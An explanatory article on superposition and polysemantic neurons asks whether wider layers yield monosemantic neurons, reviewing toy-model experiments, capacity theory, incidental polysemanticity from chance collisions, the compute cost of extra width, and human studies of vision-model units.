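# Do wider layers make neurons easier to interpret, and what does the extra width cost in compute?

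## Why one neuron responds to several features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A typical layer computes weighted sums of the incoming numbers, using learned weights, and applies a nonlinear function to each sum. One common function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron, and the layer's width is its number of neurons.

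Interpretability researchers try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. Single neurons are the obvious place to start, but many of them respond to several unrelated features and can't be described briefly. One proposed remedy is to widen the layers so that each feature can have its own neuron. Whether this should work depends on why neurons respond to several features.

### A neuron with three meanings

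In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They looked for a subtle quality that cats and cars might share and found none. Images generated to activate the neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, such as "there is a cat's face here" or "this text is Python". A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones, as 4e:55 does. "Feature" is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and loosely settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this is slightly circular.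 The circularity is a bigger problem for the question of width, because the definition assumes that neurons become monosemantic at some network size.

Language models have mixed neurons too. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes an attempt to use GPT-4 to explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. GPT-4's short explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. Some of that failure may be due to the explainer. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's activations into separate meanings before describing each one, and its descriptions match the activations markedly better than single-pass explanations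 do.

Neurons that respond to several features make it hard to follow a computation from neuron to neuron. As Olah and colleagues pointed out, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately. Such neurons also complicate safety work, because anyone who hopes to show that a network will never deliberately deceive its users would want a complete list of its features. If each neuron represented one feature, listing the neurons would provide that.

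### How rare features share dimensions

The activations of a layer with m neurons form a point in an m-dimensional space. In the usual picture, a feature corresponds to a direction in that space, and the more strongly the feature is present, the further the point lies along that direction. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular, so a layer that represents more than m features must give some of them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. When one feature is active, it then interferes with readouts along the directions that overlap with its own. This interference can be weak in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

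Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, showed superposition arising in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of n artificial features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

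Column wᵢ of the weight matrix W is the direction of feature i, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of learned offsets. Training minimises the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², each weighted by an importance the experimenters chose for that feature.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the model represented depended on how rare they were. When every feature was always active, the two most important got a dimension each and the other three were not represented. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, the model never represented more features than it had dimensions, however rare the features were.

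The ReLU removes negative interference without weakening the true signal. Suppose only feature 1 is active, and feature 2 points in the opposite direction. The readout for feature 2 is then negative, and the ReLU turns it into zero, which is the correct value. A negative offset can also remove small positive interference, but it slightly shrinks the true signal. Interference still causes errors when several features are active together, which seldom happens if the features are rare.

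*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through the smallest case. Two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. The first feature is recovered as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This fails only when both are present, because they cancel. That happens with probability p² and produces a squared error of 1 for each feature, so the expected error is 2p². Storing only the first feature and always guessing zero for the second gives an expected error of p. If each feature is present 1% of the time, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, a fiftyfold difference.

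The squeezed list h contains no neurons in the strict sense, since no activation function acts on it. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer. In one, 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features, which takes two neurons per feature if none are shared. When features were active on at least 30% of inputs, each neuron responded to a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1%, all were highly polysemantic. In between, neurons for the most important features tended to respond to just one feature, while others responded to several minor ones. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced several of the paper's basic results, mostly those for the simpler network. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

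### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observed property of neurons, and superposition is one explanation for it. Another is that the feature directions are not aligned with the neurons. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular and rotating them back recovers everything, so this is not superposition by the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt.

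Activation functions discourage such rotations. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special and encourages features to line up with them during training. However, features do not always line up this way. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a layer that multiplies two numbers, x and y. A natural method is to approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtract the second from the first. The neurons that do this respond to both x and y, even though the problem has only two dimensions.

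Bricken and colleagues describe another reason, which they found when they trained language models so that very few neurons could be active at once. In a simple example, a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, is present at a time. Each feature calls for a different next word. If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but must guess among three words otherwise. Its average loss, by the standard measure for language models, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favors the neuron that responds to two features. From this argument and their own experiments, they concluded that changing the architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models.

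Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the mixing in real networks comes from each cause. The cause matters because adding neurons addresses a shortage of dimensions, but features that are merely rotated relative to the neurons already have enough dimensions.

### Capacity as a budget

The toy networks show that sharing happens. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain when it pays, by treating the dimensions of a layer as a budget that training divides among features. The capacity of feature i is the fraction of a dimension it receives:

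Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

A feature's capacity is a fraction. The numerator depends only on the feature's own direction, wᵢ, and the denominator adds its overlap with every other feature. This overlap depends on the dot product wᵢ · wⱼ, which is zero when the two directions are perpendicular. Capacity ranges from 0, for a feature the layer ignores, to 1, for a feature with a dimension to itself. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

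For two equal features in one dimension, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the first feature's capacity has a numerator of 1 and a denominator of 1² + (−1)² = 2. Each feature therefore has capacity 1/2, and the total is 1, the number of dimensions. In the pentagon, each of the five features has capacity 2/5, and the total is again the number of dimensions, 2. Capacity reflects superposition but not misalignment, because rotation leaves dot products unchanged. The two features turned by 45 degrees still have a capacity of 1 each, even though each neuron responds to both.

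Diminishing returns to capacity favour splitting a dimension between features. Suppose there are two features and one dimension, and for each feature the first half-unit of capacity lowers the loss by 8 and the second by 2. Giving each feature half the dimension lowers the loss by 16, while giving one feature all of it lowers the loss by 10. If the first half-unit instead lowers the loss by 2 and the second by 8, sharing lowers the loss by only 4, while giving one feature the whole dimension still lowers it by 10. More generally, at the optimum, a little more capacity would lower the loss equally for every feature with a partial share, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss further.

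Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network whose neurons square their inputs. Whether returns diminish depends on the features' kurtosis, which is high when a quantity is usually near zero and occasionally large. Above a kurtosis of 3, the value for a normal distribution, moderately important features can share dimensions. At 3 or below, each feature gets either a whole dimension or none. Rare features have high kurtosis, so rarity favours sharing in this network too. Even then, the most important features can get full dimensions, and the least important may get none.

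### What more neurons should do

When N equally important features share D dimensions in that model, each receives a capacity of D/N, which rises towards 1 as D approaches N. This is the basis for the proposal to widen layers. Once a layer has as many neurons as there are features to represent, the features should no longer need to share dimensions, and the activation function should tend to align each feature with its own neuron.

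One way the prediction could fail is that training may not find a solution in which features don't share neurons. Training adjusts the weights in small steps from a random start, and Shi and colleagues discuss networks with more neurons than they need in which several features start on the same neuron and stay there.

The network may instead use its new neurons for new features. The capacity account makes this likely wherever features far outnumber neurons, because more total capacity lowers the threshold for a feature to receive any, so the wider layer can represent features that the narrower one ignored. In the first toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which had many more features than dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features learned, leaving them as crowded as before. Language seems to have an enormous number of rare features. Elhage and colleagues note that language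 models know of people whose names presumably turn up less than once in a million words or word fragments. They left open whether superposition would disappear with enough scale, remain a constant fraction of what a network represents, or even grow.

They also expected a network without superposition to need many more neurons for the same performance. In an ordinary layer, every neuron requires computation on every input. Designs such as mixtures of experts need less computation per added neuron because they run only some of their neurons at a time.

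### Which width, and which interpretability

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector for each token through a stack of blocks. This running vector is called the residual stream. In each block, attention first moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward layer works on each token separately. The feed-forward layer multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies an activation function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The block then adds this output to the residual stream. "Width" can mean the length of the residual stream vector or the length of the longer list inside the feed-forward layer.

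The neurons are the values in the middle of the feed-forward layer, after the activation function, and width here means the number of neurons. A designer can widen this layer without changing the length of the residual stream, so features may still overlap in the stream, from which every neuron takes its input. No activation function acts on the stream's coordinates one by one, so there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful.

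"Interpretability" is just as ambiguous, and results from different experiments are often not comparable. Experimenters know the features in a toy network and can read from the weights which neuron represents which, but they have no such list for a language model. Some ask people or another model to describe the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, some test whether a simple classifier can detect a chosen property in the activations, and others alter a neuron and observe how the output changes. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, from the claim that it can be detected to an account that correctly predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. A neuron can do well on one test and badly on another. In the absolute-value network, many neurons responded mainly to one feature and more weakly to several others, so their strongest activations seemed to reflect a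 single feature while their weaker ones reflected a mixture. The survey also cites a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found coherent patterns in the examples that most activated trained neurons about as often as in those for randomly chosen directions.

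## The 2022 toy network that was given more neurons than features

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) ran the first direct test of wider layers two months after Elhage and colleagues published their toy networks. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, they built a network whose number of neurons they could change while keeping the features and the input the same. They could then give the network more neurons than features and count how many neurons responded to just one feature.

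### The network and its three tasks

The data consist of 512 artificial features. In each example, a feature is absent with probability 63/64 and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1, so about eight features are present at a time. A fixed random matrix P compresses the feature list f into 64 numbers, x = Pf, and the network receives only x. The network learns to undo this compression, whereas the simplest network of Elhage and colleagues learned how to compress the features itself.

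A layer of k neurons lies between two weight matrices:

h = ReLU(L₁x + b)

y = L₂h

L₁ turns the 64 inputs into k sums, b is a list of k learned offsets (biases), and L₂ turns the k activations into the output y. The sizes of the input and output don't depend on k, so the experimenters could choose k freely.

Most of the results come from the decoder task, in which the network must output the strengths of all 512 features. The loss is the squared error between f and y. In the re-projector task, the target is Qf, a different random compression of the same features into 64 numbers. In the absolute-value task, the input is the compressed difference between two feature lists, P(f₁ − f₂), and the target is the absolute value of each feature's difference. Jermyn and colleagues chose tasks for which the 512 features are clearly useful, so that it makes sense to look for a neuron for each one. They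 generated new examples for every training step so that the networks could not memorise them.

### Scoring a neuron

To score neuron i, they presented each feature alone at full strength, recorded the neuron's activation each time, and divided the largest activation by the sum of them all:

rᵢ = maxⱼ hᵢ(Fⱼ) / Σⱼ max(0, hᵢ(Fⱼ))

Fⱼ is the example that contains only feature j, at strength 1. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero if the neuron never responds. If a neuron's activation is 1.0 for one feature, 0.25 for another and zero for the remaining 510, its score is 1.0/1.25 = 0.8. A neuron that responds equally to ten features scores 0.1.

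Jermyn and colleagues called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999. This is strict enough that a neuron with activations of 1.0 and 0.002 fails, because its score is about 0.998. They describe the exact threshold as arbitrary, but a slightly different one would probably have changed the counts very little, because many neurons scored exactly 1. They could do so because a ReLU turns every negative sum into zero.

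The score tests features one at a time. A neuron could therefore score 1 even if several features, each too weak to activate it alone, activate it when they occur together.

### What happened as the layer grew

Jermyn and colleagues trained decoder networks ranging from 16 neurons to more than 512. The loss fell as they added neurons until there were more neurons than features, and then it nearly stopped falling. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising as the networks got wider, and in the largest networks it was still rising late in training, after the loss had flattened. These results are for networks whose biases started out negative, a technique explained below. They fit the idea that features share a limited capacity, so that extra neurons reduce the error while neurons are scarce and afterwards mostly let more features have a neuron to themselves.

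The fraction of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at about one neuron per feature and was lower in wider networks. The count can rise while the fraction falls if the total number of neurons grows faster. In a made-up example, 300 monosemantic neurons out of 512 is 59%, while 500 out of 1,024 is 49%. There are only 512 features, so once most of them have a neuron, any further neurons can only duplicate another neuron's feature, respond to several features, or do nothing. The count is more useful to someone who wants a complete list of the network's features, while the fraction matters more to someone who picks a neuron and hopes to describe it.

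Some of the fall in the fraction may be due to short training. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that it would have risen in the widest networks with longer training. They also trained wider networks on fewer examples per step, with 16,384 at 512 neurons and 8,192 at 1,024.

They repeated the sweep with features that varied widely in frequency, like words in a language, where a few are common and most are rare. The number of monosemantic neurons then kept increasing for even longer after the loss had flattened. They attribute this to the network still learning the rarest features, which hardly affect the average error. If so, a flat loss curve is weak evidence that the neurons have stopped changing.

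Short training probably doesn't fully explain the result, because many neurons were still mixed in a later experiment with far more neurons to spare. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary networks with 4,096 neurons on data from 25 clusters, each with its own rule for the correct output. This gave the networks more than 160 neurons per cluster. They called a neuron specialised if its weights lined up with the centre of one cluster and with the input direction that mattered there. They checked whether more than half of a specialised neuron's squared activation came from its own cluster, a much looser test than r > 0.999.

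With ReLU, 3,879 neurons made a meaningful contribution to the output. About 16% of these were specialised, and about two-thirds of the specialised ones also passed the activation test for monosemanticity, so about 10% of the contributing neurons met both criteria. With ReGLU, which multiplies the output of a ReLU by a second weighted sum, only 406 neurons contributed, but about 42% of them met both criteria. Switching from ReLU to ReGLU therefore raised the proportion about fourfold at the same width. Both networks had more neurons than features, so a shortage of neurons can't explain why the other contributing neurons didn't meet both criteria.

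### Equal loss, different neurons

In the 2022 network, too, the number of monosemantic neurons depended on more than width. Jermyn and colleagues trained several decoder networks with 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features, and varied only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. All the networks reached nearly the same loss. At low learning rates they were mostly polysemantic, and many neurons responded to a large share of the 512 features. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. In total, 513 neurons were monosemantic, about half the layer.

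*Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), summarizes the experiment as showing that more neurons per layer reduce polysemanticity but require more computation. This matches the counts in the sweep but omits the learning rate, which determined whether most features got their own neuron at a fixed width. With 1,024 neurons, every feature could have had its own, but training didn't always produce that arrangement.

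Nobody knows what algorithm the mixed networks use. Most of their polysemantic neurons respond to most of the features, so they can't be there to cancel interference between particular pairs of features. Jermyn and colleagues tried to identify the algorithm by reordering the neurons to look for patterns, comparing their responses, holding some of them at fixed values, and watching what changed when several features were present.

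They suspect that the clean and mixed networks lie in separate basins, so training would have to pass through worse weights to get from one to the other. If a path of equally good weights joined them, the neurons should have kept changing after the loss flattened, but they mostly didn't when the features were equally common. This evidence is indirect, and they hold the view only weakly.

They also left the effect of the learning rate unexplained. One possible explanation comes from Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), who studied stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of training on small random batches, in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*. With a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss, and the loss stops falling. Meanwhile, the randomness of the batches tends to shrink whatever the network doesn't need to fit the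 data. They argue that in a network with one ReLU layer, this favours neurons that are active on as few training examples as possible.

A neuron that is rarely active has less opportunity to respond to many features, so the argument implies an effect in the right direction, but it may not apply here. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed plain gradient descent on a fixed set of examples, whereas Jermyn and colleagues used a more elaborate training method, LAMB, and new examples at every step.

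### Starting with silent neurons

The monosemantic neurons also had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic neurons had positive ones. As in the earlier toy networks, a negative bias can remove weak interference.

A rough calculation shows how large the bias has to be here. Suppose a neuron's weights point along its feature's direction and are scaled so that the feature at full strength produces a sum of 1. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√64, or 0.125. If eight other features are present at random strengths, their overlaps typically shift the sum by about 0.2 in either direction. A bias of −0.4 would keep the neuron inactive through nearly all such shifts. For most neurons, it would also block every other feature presented alone, which a score of 1 requires.

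Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried making the starting biases negative by subtracting 1 from each neuron's small random starting bias. Early in training, the weighted sum that reaches a neuron is typically about √ε, where ε is the frequency of each feature. For ε = 1/64 that is 1/8, which is much too small to overcome a bias of −1, so all the neurons are inactive. This stalls training, because small changes to the weights have no effect on the loss when no neuron is active.

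To start the network learning, they applied weight decay to the biases alone, which moves each bias slightly towards zero at every step. Eventually the biases are close enough to zero for a few inputs to activate a few neurons. The weights then begin to change, and the network learns its features while the biases are still negative. For the second half of training they turned the decay off, so the finished network is at a minimum of the original loss.

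This produced highly monosemantic decoder networks at every learning rate they tried, with a loss at least as good as before. The exact starting bias didn't matter much as long as it was below about −√ε. In that range, 30–50% of the 1,024 neurons became monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neurons per feature. With starting biases closer to zero, that number dropped quickly. The method also worked with GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, but only in a narrow range of starting biases around −1.

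A more common way to keep neurons mostly inactive is an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the activations, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the loss. Jermyn and colleagues' best network trained this way was about as monosemantic as the one with negative starting biases, but its error on the task was somewhat higher. An L1 penalty changes what training minimises, so a strong penalty harms performance on the task and a weak one leaves neurons responding to several features. Negative starting biases affect only which minimum training reaches. But if they decay too fast, they nearly vanish before the network has learned its features, and if they decay too slowly, training takes a long time. The two methods can be used together.

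Jermyn and colleagues also tried adjusting each neuron's bias according to how often the neuron was active, but this worked no better than simple decay. The idea later proved useful for training sparse autoencoders, separate wide networks that represent a trained model's activations using a few features at a time. The training method in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) adjusts each neuron's bias until the neuron is active at a chosen frequency. Each neuron then aligns only with features that occur about that often.

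The effect of negative starting biases on loss depended on the network's width. With 16 to 128 neurons, the loss was indistinguishable from that of networks whose biases started near zero. With 256, 384 and 512 neurons it was slightly higher, and with more than 512 it was lower. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that one neuron per feature is the natural solution to this task when there are enough neurons, and that mixing features compensates for having too few. They also state that a network with fewer neurons than features can be monosemantic without a higher loss. Their comparison supports this at 128 neurons and below, but not quite between 256 and 512.

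### What the neurons compute

In the clean decoder networks, when a feature has one monosemantic neuron, the output for that feature stays near zero until the feature's strength reaches about 0.4, because a weaker reading is probably interference. The output then rises in a straight line that stays below the true strength, since there is always some chance that the reading is false. A single ReLU allows only one bend in the output, so the straight part is a compromise between fitting medium strengths and fitting high ones.

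A second neuron for the same feature adds another bend. The output is then zero at low feature strengths, rises steeply, and follows the true value closely from a strength of about 0.8. The second neuron therefore makes the estimate more accurate. When Jermyn and colleagues lowered the feature frequency from 1/64 to 1/256, there was less interference, and the bends moved down to about 0.3 and 0.6.

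At the highest learning rate, some of the extra neurons ended up with strongly negative biases, so they almost never became active and contributed little or nothing.

Each of the clean 1,024-neuron networks also contained 65 neurons with positive biases, which responded to many features. The number of these neurons rose with the size of the input, from 33 with 32 inputs to 130 with 128 inputs. Together, they usually add 0.09 to 0.16 of each feature's strength to its output. When a reading is faint, the monosemantic neurons alone would give exactly zero. The added amount improves the estimate because there is still some chance that the feature is present, so the best guess is slightly above zero.

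The positive biases keep most of these neurons' sums above zero, where a ReLU changes nothing, so the group acts almost like a plain matrix. A matrix with 64 inputs can preserve at most 64 independent directions, so having many more than 64 such neurons would add little. This is also consistent with the size of the correction, since 64 directions shared evenly among 512 features come to 64/512, or 0.125, per feature. Jermyn and colleagues could not explain why the number of neurons is always slightly above the number of inputs. The group's function is clear, although none of its 65 neurons can be described by naming a feature.

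### Too many features at once

All this depends on only a few features being present at a time. With 1,024 neurons, the network had the most monosemantic neurons when each feature appeared in about 1 example in 32, or about 16 features at a time. The number fell as features became more frequent, and almost none remained when about 128 features were present at a time, twice the number of inputs.

The size of the input sets the limit. Recovering a long list of mostly zero values from d numbers is called compressed sensing. Exact recovery requires d to be at least some constant times Nε log(1/ε), where N is the number of features and Nε is the average number present. With natural logarithms and leaving out the constant, this comes to about 33 for ε = 1/64, 55 for 1/32 and 89 for 1/16. The network has 64 inputs, so the decline begins about where exact recovery should start to fail, although the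 theory doesn't fix the constant and the close match may be luck. Beyond that point the network can only approximate the features. Monosemantic neurons gradually became fewer and weaker as polysemantic ones became more numerous and stronger.

The network always had twice as many neurons as features, so a wide layer is not enough to make neurons interpretable if the features are packed too tightly in its input to separate. The residual stream could limit transformers in the same way.

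Monosemanticity also declined when features were very rare, because each feature appeared so seldom in training that the negative biases had mostly decayed before the network learned much. Slower decay and longer training brought back many of the monosemantic neurons.

### Harder and more realistic tasks

The re-projector task gave much the same results as the decoder task, again with roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature. This is mildly encouraging because the network developed neurons for individual features even though the task only required it to output another compressed list of 64 numbers.

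Clean networks were harder to produce on the absolute-value task, where each feature can be positive or negative and needs a neuron for each sign. Jermyn and colleagues used 2,048 neurons for it and changed the score to add up a neuron's responses to the positive and negative versions of each feature. Training again produced both clean and mixed networks, but this time the more monosemantic ones had lower loss. Negative starting biases produced clean networks reliably only when combined with a high learning rate or slow decay, probably because this task takes longer to learn and the biases passed through the useful range too soon. Very slow decay means very long training. As an alternative, they suggested a penalty that pulls the biases towards a negative value throughout training, and in early trials it gave more monosemantic networks than starting the biases near zero did.

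In 2022, Jermyn and colleagues expected "much low-hanging fruit" in improving the method. In May 2023, Jermyn and six other researchers wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that further experiments had convinced them that solutions to superposition "won't be extremely low-hanging fruit". They had turned to extracting features from already trained models. Later that year, Bricken and colleagues, including Jermyn and Schiefer, reported that tests on more realistic tasks suggested the equal losses were specific to the task chosen in 2022.

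Part of the difference comes from how error is measured. The toy networks minimise squared error, under which a clean network and a mixed one can do equally well. Language models train on a different loss, which favoured the two-feature neuron in the example with four possible next words.

### The price of the extra neurons

In the toy network, L₁ has 64 weights per neuron and L₂ has 512, for a total of 576 per neuron. The network therefore has 294,912 weights with 512 neurons and twice as many, 589,824, with 1,024. The 2,048 neurons used for the absolute-value task need 1,179,648 weights. The biases add only one number per neuron. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per example, so doubling the number of neurons also doubles the arithmetic.

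For the decoder task, doubling the layer from 512 to 1,024 neurons improved accuracy only a little. It made room for nearly every feature to have its own neuron, but using that room still required the right learning rate or starting bias. Changing either adds no weights. Eight-ninths of the weights are in L₂, because the network has to output all 512 features separately. A feed-forward layer in a language model doesn't have such a long output, so its proportions are different, but its compute also grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

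Jermyn and colleagues tried to get the extra neurons without the extra arithmetic by leaving out connections. They chose each network's connections at random before training and kept them fixed. With half the connections left out, 2,048 neurons need about 589,824 weights, the same as 1,024 fully connected neurons. But leaving out even a modest share of the connections raised the loss so much that fully connected networks did better for the same amount of arithmetic.

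One possible reason is that the matrix P spreads every feature across all 64 inputs. A neuron that reads only 32 of them gets more interference from other features, because random directions typically overlap by about 0.18 in 32 dimensions, compared with 0.125 in 64. Another is that a monosemantic neuron mainly needs the output connection to its own feature, and a random pattern is as likely to remove that connection as any of the other 511, most of which could go. Jermyn and colleagues thought that a more sophisticated choice of connections might avoid the problem, and later experiments with sparse connections had more success.

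## Where more neurons did not give clearer ones

Jermyn and colleagues found that training could leave neurons responding to more than one feature even when there were two neurons for every feature, and they couldn't fully explain why. One possible cause is the network's random starting weights, which make one neuron respond to a given feature slightly more than the others do. Training can then amplify that difference. If the same neuron starts out responding most to two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes, it may end up representing both.

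In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity, because the network can reach a low loss without it. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report from the same project, analyzes the mechanism in a small network.

### Two features that start on the same neuron

The network has n features and m neurons, with m at least as large as n. Like the first toy network of Elhage and colleagues, it encodes a list of features and is trained to rebuild it. It has no biases, and its loss includes an L1 penalty on the neurons' activations. Each training example contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. Wᵢ lists the weights from feature i to the m neurons, so when feature i is present, the activations equal Wᵢ. The output for feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ). The ReLU acts only on the output, so a neuron's activation can be negative.

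The output is perfect only if every Wᵢ has length 1 and every dot product between different features is zero or negative. One solution gives each feature its own neuron, with a weight of 1. Two features can also share a neuron if their weights are 1 and −1, because the ReLU removes the negative interference. Both solutions have the same error and the same L1 penalty, so the starting weights determine which one training reaches.

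At the start, every feature has small random weights to all the neurons. Reducing the error makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, at a rate of 1 − ‖Wᵢ‖², where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of Wᵢ. The L1 penalty shrinks every weight at the same rate, λ, whatever its size. Ignoring interference from other features, a weight grows only if its size exceeds

θ = λ / (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)

Suppose λ is 0.01 and 1 − ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.1, which puts the threshold at 0.1. A weight of 0.15 gains 0.015 and loses 0.01, so it grows, while a weight of 0.05 gains only 0.005 and loses the same 0.01, so it shrinks. As the small weights vanish, ‖Wᵢ‖ gets closer to 1 and the threshold rises, which eliminates more weights until one is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

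Suppose two features each end up with a nonzero weight only on the same neuron, so their dot product depends on that neuron alone. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature causes a false reading of the other, and training to reduce this error shrinks both weights until at least one reaches zero. If the signs are opposite, the dot product is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so there is no error and nothing in training separates the two features.

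The L1 penalty matters because it makes each feature settle on a single neuron. Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity.

### Counting the collisions

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1/m chance of starting with the same leading neuron. The expected number of colliding pairs is therefore

n(n − 1) / 2m

About half of these pairs have opposite signs and stay together, so roughly n²/4m neurons should end up with two features. For 512 features, the number in Jermyn and colleagues' network, the formulas give:

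| Neurons | Pairs that start on the same neuron | Pairs that stay there |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 256 | 128 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 64 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 16 |
| 16,384 | 8 | 4 |
| 130,816 | 1 | 0.5 |

The experiments in *Incidental polysemanticity* used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of shared neurons followed the predicted trend, which falls from about 64 in the narrowest network to about 4 in the widest.

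With 512 features, it takes about 131,000 neurons to reduce the expected number of chance collisions to one. That is 256 times the 512 neurons that would be enough if a shortage of dimensions were the only cause of mixing. At 576 weights per neuron, as in Jermyn and colleagues' decoder network, the wider layer would have about 75 million weights instead of 295,000. The required width grows with the square of the number of features, so a million features would need about 500 billion neurons.

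Those figures apply when almost no neurons may be shared. When neurons far outnumber features, the proportion of features that collide is roughly n/m, for n features and m neurons. With ten neurons per feature, about one feature in ten starts with the same strongest neuron as another feature, and about one in twenty continues to share it. Extra width therefore reduces incidental polysemanticity, but each halving of that proportion takes twice as many neurons.

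### How far the collision count applies

One reader of the post objected that the result probably depends on showing the network one feature at a time. When two features that share a neuron with opposite signs are both present, they cancel, which causes an error that training could correct. The reader predicted that mixing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features appeared independently and often enough. One of the researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that it would be worth varying how often they do.

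Jermyn and colleagues' results give some support to the objection. About eight features were present at a time in their 1,024-neuron network. The formula predicts about 64 lasting collisions there, but at the highest learning rate, nearly every feature had its own neuron. Besides co-occurrence, their network differed in having biases and a ReLU, which prevented features from using a neuron's negative side. They also obtained a clean network with an L1 penalty, so such a penalty doesn't always leave many features sharing neurons.

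Chance collisions don't explain their mixed networks very well either. The collision argument predicts neurons with two features, but these networks have neurons with a large share of all 512 features.

Incidental polysemanticity depends on the path training takes, so changing the training might remove it without a much wider layer. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and training a little longer. Each copy might then take over one of the features. This adds one neuron per collision, or about 64 in the 1,024-neuron example. The post reports no test of this method, which also requires finding the shared neurons first.

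### Nine image classifiers judged by people

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large trained network, so researchers can't count them. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, instead measured how well people could predict what activates a unit. A unit in this study is usually a channel, a detector that the network applies at every position in the image.

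In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that weakly activated it, then chose which of two new images activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. The nine models ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

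With real photographs as the examples, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. No model was clearly easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower. The closest comparison to a test of width was between ResNet-50 and a widened version of it, WideResNet-50. Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically relevant difference between any of the models. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million didn't help either.

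A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. The two new images were the most and least activating in the whole dataset, which made the choice as easy as possible. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, starting with the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell steeply. Knowing what activated a unit most strongly helped participants much less with its more ordinary responses.

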